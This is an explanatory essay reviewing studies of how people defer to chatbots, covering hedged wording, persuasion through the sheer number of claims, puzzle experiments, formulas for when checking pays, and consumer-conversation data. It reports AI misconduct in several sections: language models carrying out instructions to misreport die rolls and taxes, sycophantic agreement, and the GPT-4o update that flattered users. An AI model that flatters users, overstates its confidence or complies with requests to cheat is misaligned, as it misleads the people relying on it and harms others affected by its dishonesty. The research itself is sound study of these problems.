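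Readers also trusted answers most when the model wrote "I am sure", less when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and least when it wrote "I am not sure". The hedged answers often included reasons for doubt, because the team had asked the models to explain why they were unsure, so the experiment didn't test wording alone. But the pattern was the same in a further experiment, with 81 people, in which models rewrote existing explanations to sound more or less certain.

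The team then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its hidden confidence, by keeping only the second-round ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the team picked the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, calibration error was 0.20 and AUC was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

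Honest wording didn't improve people's decisions, though. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They could now see which answers were doubtful but had no better ones of their own. So heavy deference isn't always excessive, even when people's confidence is badly miscalibrated.

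### Changing only the hedge

When people have little else to judge by, a confident or doubtful phrase can strongly affect whether they rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96 percent of the time, and on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time. The task didn't use real answers, which give people more information to judge by.

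Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, added hedges to real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. In September 2023, they gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some people also saw Copilot's answers, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. For some groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" on a random half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or general ("It's unclear, but it seems…"), and changed nothing else. Everyone could click the sources or search the web.

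| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |

The 58 percent for people without AI is how often they happened to give the same answer as the AI, since they never saw its answers. Compared with seeing no hedges, seeing first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI, raised accuracy and made people less keen to use the system. General hedges had no significant effect on any of these. Neither kind of hedge changed how trustworthy people thought the system was.

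People relied too much on the AI on the four questions it got wrong. Without the AI, people answered 65 percent of these correctly, but those who saw its answers without hedges got only 33 percent right. First-person hedges raised that to 48 percent, undoing nearly half of the drop. On the questions that the AI got right, the hedges didn't reduce people's accuracy on average. The first-person group also did better than the group without hedges on wrong answers that carried no hedge. Perhaps seeing hedges on some answers makes people warier of all of them. These breakdowns were exploratory, and the AI was wrong half the time, which is much worse than current chatbots. With a current chatbot, hedges that make people warier could easily cause more mistakes than they prevent.

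Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a different pattern. They showed each of 800 people a picture with a short social scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's explanation. They made the explanations sound hedged, neutral or confident by swapping words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". They also planted errors in most of the explanations.

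Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that people reported an error by about 39 percent, which would lower a 50 percent chance of reporting one to 38 percent. It had no detectable effect on whether they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. People therefore checked less without deferring more, which is closer to automation bias than to authority bias. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so some of the drop may come from fewer false reports of errors. And because the questions were moral, there were no agreed right answers for judging whether people ended up worse off.

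Hedges help most when they appear only on wrong answers. In a joint task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the turns where the AI was wrong cut acceptance of those turns from 59 to 34 percent and had no significant effect on acceptance of the correct ones. But this requires knowing in advance which turns are wrong. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 were on correct turns, and acceptance of those turns fell from 87 to 49 percent.

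Other ways of showing doubt can make people rely on the AI more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on single words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more. A coarser display made them less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of checking.

### Why chatbots sound sure

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be why a chatbot's answers don't reflect whatever usable information it has about its own mistakes. In this training, raters compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a scoring model to their choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so the chatbot may learn to be more convincing than its knowledge justifies.

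A small preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose that two answers differ only in that one has a hedge, and that raters who can't check either of them pick the unhedged one 60 percent of the time. A standard scoring model assumes

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a 60 percent preference gives the unhedged answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores higher, so it may end up dropping the hedge far more than 60 percent of the time. Raters who could check the answers would mark down confident mistakes, which would push the other way.

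Steyvers and colleagues also offer an explanation based on how language models generate text. A model writes one piece at a time, so once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They compare this to the way people overrate an option after choosing it. They did not test this explanation or the one involving raters.

Most of the evidence on how confident models sound concerns older models. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues write in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that models often state their output very confidently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94 percent confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites a 2025 finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious, which is when people may need them most.

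Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide more recent data in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When told to persuade people, the models used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders, but also fewer hedges. So current chatbots may sound confident largely because they express less doubt. Their ordinary answers could differ, since in those they haven't been told to persuade anyone.

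### More claims, true or not

The same experiments provide the best evidence on whether information or manner persuades people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, then rated their agreement again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

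The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. The debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second study, the debaters returned after coaching, and the researchers limited one version of the AI to roughly human length and speed. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the restricted one did no better than them. Restricting the AI also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Emphatic words and hedges didn't account for the AI's advantage.

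This suggests that information, rather than a forceful manner, makes the models persuasive, but the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at the same time. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the numbers of words and claims together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better. This supports the information explanation, although they did not assign the number of claims at random.

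The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in how much people's views changed, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they read was false. If the manager is like these people, an invented figure about Polish restaurants will sway her about as much as a real one.

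The AI's effect mostly wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But someone who signs a lease the same afternoon does so before the effect has faded.

Studies of explanations mostly fit this pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who got explanations didn't report relying on the AI more than people who got none, and were no more confident in their decisions. High certainty from the AI made people slightly more confident, with or without explanations.

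### Trusting the machine or the answer

Authority bias would mean that people give the same text more weight because a chatbot wrote it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises research on older systems, which found effects in both directions. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found what they called algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans. In other settings, Logg and colleagues (2019) found algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible, because people may trust a machine more than a person at first but forgive its mistakes less.

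People don't always start out trusting a machine, either. In a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, described in the same summary, a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. Labels seem to matter less with newer language models. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. If a label makes a message neither more nor less persuasive, "authority" is a poor description of the machine's influence.

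In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the three groups, so the higher ratings don't show that people deferred to the chatbot. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, however, an AI instructed to persuade raised nearly 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. The results may differ because Maier's chatbots were there to advise rather than to raise money.

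Even in Maier and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots didn't earn those ratings by reputation alone. They shared more facts than the human advisers did, and more often gave an opinion and reasons for it. Trusting an adviser who does this is often sensible. A human consultant has to work to produce thirty relevant facts about Polish restaurants, so detail is decent evidence of effort and knowledge. A chatbot can produce thirty facts in seconds whether or not it has good grounds for them. People who still treat detail as a sign of care are applying a rule that used to work, which is a different mistake from deferring to an authority.

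Past accuracy would be a better guide, and Dietvorst's result suggests that people do react to mistakes when they see them, sometimes too strongly. Experiments on wording give people little chance to see mistakes, since Park's participants each saw one answer and Kim's saw eight. The manager will have used her chatbot for months, but she rarely finds out whether it was right about something as large as a market. She will have to judge its answer on Poland from two years of dishwasher sales, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

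## When following the chatbot's answer is reasonable

The manager has to decide about Poland before she can find out whether the chatbot is right. Whether she should follow its answer depends mostly on how often it is right compared with how often she is, and on how well she can spot its mistakes.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, January 2026) reported three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer wrongly about half the time.

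The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. Here is an invented example. A dishwasher and its stand cost 1,100 euros together, and the dishwasher costs 1,000 euros more than the stand. How much is the stand? Many people think of 100 euros first, but then the dishwasher would cost 1,100 euros and the pair 1,200. The right answer is 50 euros, which makes the dishwasher 1,050. Checking an answer takes a few seconds, so such puzzles are a good test of whether people bother to check.

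The first experiment gave puzzles to 359 people in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had GPT-4o built into the survey and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

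| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 points when the chatbot was wrong (Shaw and Nave report 15). These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

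People who had the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Getting more wrong answers from it didn't make them significantly less confident. Both groups' confidence exceeded their results, by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

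### Deadlines and rewards

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle everyone did without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 47 to 33 percent. Under time pressure, people who opened the chat at least twice solved 71 percent of puzzles when the chatbot was right, but only 12 percent when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use it and may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results, but a reliable chatbot seems especially useful to someone in a hurry.

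In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right ones. But when the chatbot was set to be wrong, they solved only 46 percent of the puzzles, compared with 64 percent without it.

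The experiment changed rewards and feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. This matters to employers, who can easily pay for accuracy but can rarely tell staff within seconds whether a business decision was right.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation of additional trust. But the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have made some people report more trust in it. Across the three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

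### Does following a wrong answer prove surrender?

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender, in which people barely check the chatbot's answer, from offloading, in which they strategically hand over part of a task and keep thinking about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that in surrender the output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it. Under Risko and Gilbert's broader definition, both would count as offloading.

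Shaw and Nave measured surrender on the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and then solving the puzzle as offloading. Surrender made up 73 percent of cases and offloading 20 percent. In the remaining 7 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Rewards and feedback cut surrender to 58 percent.

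The labels don't fit the definitions well. Someone who studies the chatbot's explanation for two minutes, tries to check it and gets fooled is still labelled as having surrendered, while someone who ignores its answer and solves the puzzle herself has handed over very little of the work.

A bigger problem is that the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give without help. People working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. If the people who consulted the chatbot were typical, about 54 of every 100 would have gone wrong anyway, mostly with the same tempting answer. About 80 went wrong after seeing the chatbot's wrong answer, so it misled roughly 26 in 100. People consulted it on 53 percent of those puzzles, and 53 percent of 26 is about 14, which matches the drop in accuracy in the experiment.

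About two thirds of the people who followed a wrong answer may have agreed with it, so a following rate of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of people gave up their own judgement. The chatbot could still have harmed the people who agreed by removing a doubt that would have made them check, and their higher confidence is consistent with this. The link with intelligence has a similar weakness, since people who are good at puzzles would reject "100 euros" more often even if they trusted the chatbot as much as others did.

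### The break-even point

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may be optimal. In April 2026, Nave said that if the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it" (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026).

Nobody knows in advance whether a particular answer is right, but we can work out how often the chatbot has to be right for access to it to pay. Call that share p. Access gains 25 points when the chatbot is right and loses 15 when it is wrong, so it pays if

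25p − 15(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5 percent

With the unrounded figures, the break-even point is 36 percent, so people like these participants would do better with a chatbot that answers only 40 percent of puzzles correctly than with no chatbot.

In the experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent for those without it. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where Shaw and Nave work, concluded from the results that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But even with that deference, people did slightly better on average with the chatbot.

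The break-even point is so low because the puzzles are hard. Participants working alone were right 46 percent of the time, so accepting every answer would improve their results if the chatbot was right more often than that. Their actual break-even point was even lower because they didn't accept every answer.

The break-even point is higher for people who are better at the task. The same calculation for the third experiment gives 31 percent without rewards and feedback and 53 percent with them. These figures are rough, because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. But the increase makes sense, because people who tried harder solved more alone and had more to lose from bad advice. If the dishwasher manager has sold to Polish restaurants for ten years, she needs a much better chatbot for its advice to be worth following than a colleague who has never been to Poland.

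### Knowing how often it is right

To use a break-even point, a person has to know how accurate the chatbot is on the kind of question she is asking. But according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people tend to take success at one task as evidence of wider competence. This inference works fairly well with humans, whose abilities often carry over from one task to another, but is riskier with models.

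Shaw described on the call how offloading could turn into surrender. Someone has a chatbot write code, sees that the code works and comes to trust the chatbot. She then asks it about her mental health, where it may be much less accurate and she gets no such feedback. Neither Shaw nor Nave has tested whether this happens, which would take months of observation.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell harmful deference from good sense. So in five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and used a chatbot model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

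In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 6 percent. In another experiment, when no money was at stake, people were right 28 percent of the time on their own and 10 percent with the AI, but their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these terms, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so answering was reasonable given their mistaken belief that the AI was reliable on these questions.

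The researchers had chosen the questions to make that belief wrong. When they tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to such models would have had good reason to expect a right answer.

Even so, money changed people's behaviour less than would be expected if they had any doubt about the AI. In one experiment, participants read a reminder of the stakes before every question. Those who had the AI declined to answer 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent without stakes, while those without it declined 41 percent of the time. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically. The manager can also say she doesn't know yet and spend a week phoning restaurants in Warsaw before deciding. These experiments suggest that people are less likely to do this when they already have an answer.

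### When checking helps

Checking the chatbot's answers, as people often recommend, can make results worse, because a person who checks will also reject some right answers.

Suppose that the manager checks each answer, and works out her own when she rejects one. Let a be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, d the share of its errors she catches, f the share of its right answers she wrongly rejects, and q her own accuracy after rejecting an answer. Then

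total accuracy = a(1 − f + fq) + (1 − a)dq

The first part covers the chatbot's correct answers, which she either accepts or rejects and, if she rejects them, works out herself. The second part covers the errors she catches and fixes. The table shows what happens to 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, 900 of them correct.

| | Weak checking (d = 0.4, f = 0.2, q = 0.5) | Strong checking (d = 0.8, f = 0.05, q = 0.8) |
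|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Right answers rejected, then worked out correctly | 90 | 36 |
| Wrong answers caught and corrected | 20 | 64 |
| Total right | 830 | 955 |

If she accepted every answer, she would be right 900 times out of 1,000. The weak checker fixes 20 errors but makes 90 right answers wrong, so her accuracy falls to 0.83. The strong checker fixes 64 errors and makes 9 right answers wrong, so her accuracy rises to about 0.96.

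Checking beats accepting everything when

d/f > a(1 − q) / ((1 − a)q)

For the weak checker, the right-hand side is 9, so she would have to be nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. She is only twice as likely. The strong checker needs a ratio of 2.25 and has 16. But if the chatbot were right 99 percent of the time, she would need almost 25 and would do slightly better by accepting every answer. As chatbots improve, people have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones for routine checking to be worthwhile.

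In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who had rewards and feedback rejected about 8 percent of the chatbot's right answers and corrected 37 percent of its wrong ones. With a chatbot that is right half the time, this behaviour gives an accuracy of 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for accepting every answer. With one that is right 90 percent of the time, it gives 87 percent, slightly worse than accepting every answer, although the participants might have behaved differently with a better chatbot.

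### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose opening the Polish branch would earn 30,000 euros if the chatbot's recommendation is right and lose 300,000 if it is wrong. If such recommendations are right 90 percent of the time, following them loses 3,000 euros on average. The chatbot would have to be right about 91 percent of the time to break even. For an email to a supplier, where a mistake would require only an apology, 70 percent might be enough. Checking takes time, so it makes sense to focus on answers where an error would do the most harm.

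The formula also assumes that she catches the same share of every kind of error. In practice she will miss the ones she would have made herself, as the puzzles illustrate. If she and the chatbot both rely on the same trade website for information about Polish restaurants, she will find the website's mistakes plausible when the chatbot repeats them. Shared errors can also spread across companies. If five dishwasher firms ask the same chatbot for advice, they may all make the mistake of opening a branch in Kraków, whereas five consultants might have given them different answers.

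The values of d and q can also change over time. Experiments that take the chatbot away suggest that people who get answers from it often learn less, and someone who has never assessed a market will find it hard to spot a bad estimate. A strong checker who stops practising could become a weak one without noticing, because she sees few signs of the loss when the chatbot is right nine times in ten. Accepting every answer may therefore be her best policy this year but leave her worse off in five years, when she faces a question the chatbot can't handle.

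Accuracy also doesn't determine who is responsible. If the branch fails, her managing director will ask why she recommended it, and she can explain only the reasoning she has followed. A company might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to have somebody who understands the decision and can answer for it.

### Handing over the dirty work

People may also delegate a task to avoid being responsible for how it gets done. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first ones, people saw ten rolls of a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple computer program report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

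| How people reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People were more likely to ask for cheating the less explicitly they had to ask for it. The results were almost the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate.

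The dial exaggerates the difference somewhat. Only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so a person who moved it one notch from there counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

Chatbots take instructions in ordinary language, so the team also had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and a machine agent. The participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment, people reported income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross, and they asked machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they intended the machine to declare 83 percent of their income and the human 85 percent.

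Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 percent of them in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all since replaced, so these rates may not apply to current chatbots. In the die task, reminding the models about fairness did little to reduce cheating, except in GPT-4. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions.

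In the die task, a person could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and no one's career was at stake. But the difference between human and machine agents matters to a company. If the manager tells a junior analyst to leave the leasing problem out of a loan application, the analyst may refuse or go to the manager's boss. If the manager gives the job to a chatbot instead, she loses a colleague who might have objected, however accurate the chatbot is.

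Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game in which the whole group shares a risk. People may be more willing to delegate dishonest acts when the gain is private.

### Deference in real conversations

Participants in experiments have to answer the questions they get, whereas people who use a chatbot at home decide what to ask and how much to trust it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work for Anthropic.

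They don't consider deference harmful in itself, and compare it to a patient's trust in a doctor, which is fine if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. They also don't consider it harmful to lose a skill, such as navigating by the stars, if the person can still see the world accurately and act on her values. They looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person believed or did afterwards.

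One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. Someone who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps control of the decision would get a mild rating for delegating actions, while someone who hands over many decisions in different parts of life would get a severe one.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe rating, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076 percent rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

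Moderate or severe ratings of any kind applied to about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. A programmer can check the chatbot's answer by running the code, but an answer about whether someone's partner is a narcissist is harder to test.

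Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that people had adopted false beliefs, and often acted on them, in 0.048 percent of conversations. In 0.018 percent, people had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

The true rates could be higher, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly, or lower, because the ratings are imprecise. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level on the four-point scale separates moderate from severe. Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the reported figure for false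 beliefs. The team warns against treating its results as precise estimates.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. The chatbots may have changed, and so may the people who use them or leave ratings.

Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that following the chatbot was reasonable.

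The study can't show whether deference helps more than it harms overall, because it didn't count the people who benefited from following good advice. The chatbot rarely made things up outright. Users most often came to false beliefs because it endorsed what they already thought.

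## How agreement with a leader's ideas can distort decisions

A chatbot that endorses what its user already thinks is a particular problem for leaders, who have the power to act on its approval. The dishwasher manager told hers that Poland looked like the obvious next step, and it recommended Poland. Its approval is useful to her only if it would have been less likely to approve of a bad idea. Sycophancy shrinks the difference between how likely it is to approve of good and bad ideas, and she can't easily see by how much.

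### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it when developers train chatbots on raters' choices between answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed a collection of such choices from Anthropic. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and used these to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Their predictions were right 71.3 percent of the time on pairs set aside for testing, about as often as those of a far larger model trained on the same data. When two answers were otherwise alike, raters tended to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs.

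Newer work puts less of the blame on raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same Anthropic data and two other collections, and considered whether the user deserved agreement. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often occurred when agreement was appropriate. A rater who prefers "yes, that's right" when the user is right is rewarding accuracy, so training on that choice doesn't necessarily teach a chatbot to flatter.

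A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, then learns to imitate example answers, and finally learns from people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three models with public training recipes at each of these stages. Much of the sycophancy was already there by the end of the second stage, and on most tests the third often made little or no difference. In all three models, the four most sycophantic sets of training data were collections of example answers.

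If the same is true of commercial chatbots, their developers could have prevented some of the sycophancy by choosing better examples, and can't simply blame users for liking it. But companies may also train chatbots on users' ratings, which could add pressure toward sycophancy that these three models never faced. OpenAI tried this in a 2025 update, which it withdrew because the model had become too sycophantic.

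### The update OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

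OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights could do this. Suppose a frank reply to a business plan scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.9 with users. If users' ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74. The chatbot can therefore switch from frank to flattering replies once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total.

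In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

The decision to release the update is itself a case of leaders misreading approval. OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version, which was flattering them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before the release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave the users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts, which it now considers a mistake.

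### Advice on personal conflicts

The best evidence on how sycophancy affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, and that sycophancy had harmful effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues with the same title describes two of the experiments in detail.

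The team tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced the leading ones, so the rates are a poor guide to how much chatbots flatter users in late 2026.

The headline figure is also hard to interpret. For requests for personal advice, the preprint reports that the models affirmed the user's actions 47 percent more than humans, who did so 39 percent of the time. It labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests that the gap is 47 percentage points and that the models affirmed the user about 86 percent of the time. A relative increase of 47 percent would mean a rate of 57 percent. The human and model rates both exclude replies that took no explicit side. The team started with 3,027 requests, but only 885 replies counted for a typical model. The models still affirmed users more than humans did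 when the team counted the excluded replies in various ways.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these people were, but the models said on average that the person wasn't at fault in 51 percent of cases. Choosing between the two verdicts at random would give 50 percent, so to tell flattery from poor judgement, we also need to know how often the models side with people whom the forum cleared.

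In the first of the preprint's two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. They read either a reply from GPT-4o that took their side or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The team had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People then rated, among other things, how right they had been and whether they should apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour.

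| Effect of the agreeing chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How right the person felt | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People who were told they were right became more certain of it, less willing to reconcile and more willing to use the AI again. The first two effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, which is the more realistic test.

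The biggest weakness is that neither experiment had a neutral chatbot. The table compares a chatbot that agrees with one that disagrees, so some of the one-point difference in the live experiment may come from people feeling less right after eight rounds of messages with the chatbot that disagreed. Also, nobody judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who felt more right may have been right. The team measured what people said they would do, but didn't check whether anyone apologised.

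For the imagined disputes, the team also had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The friendly tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make up with the other person, though it slightly affected how they saw the chatbot. If business advice works the same way, a formal report that approves of a manager's plan would mislead her about as much as a friendly one.

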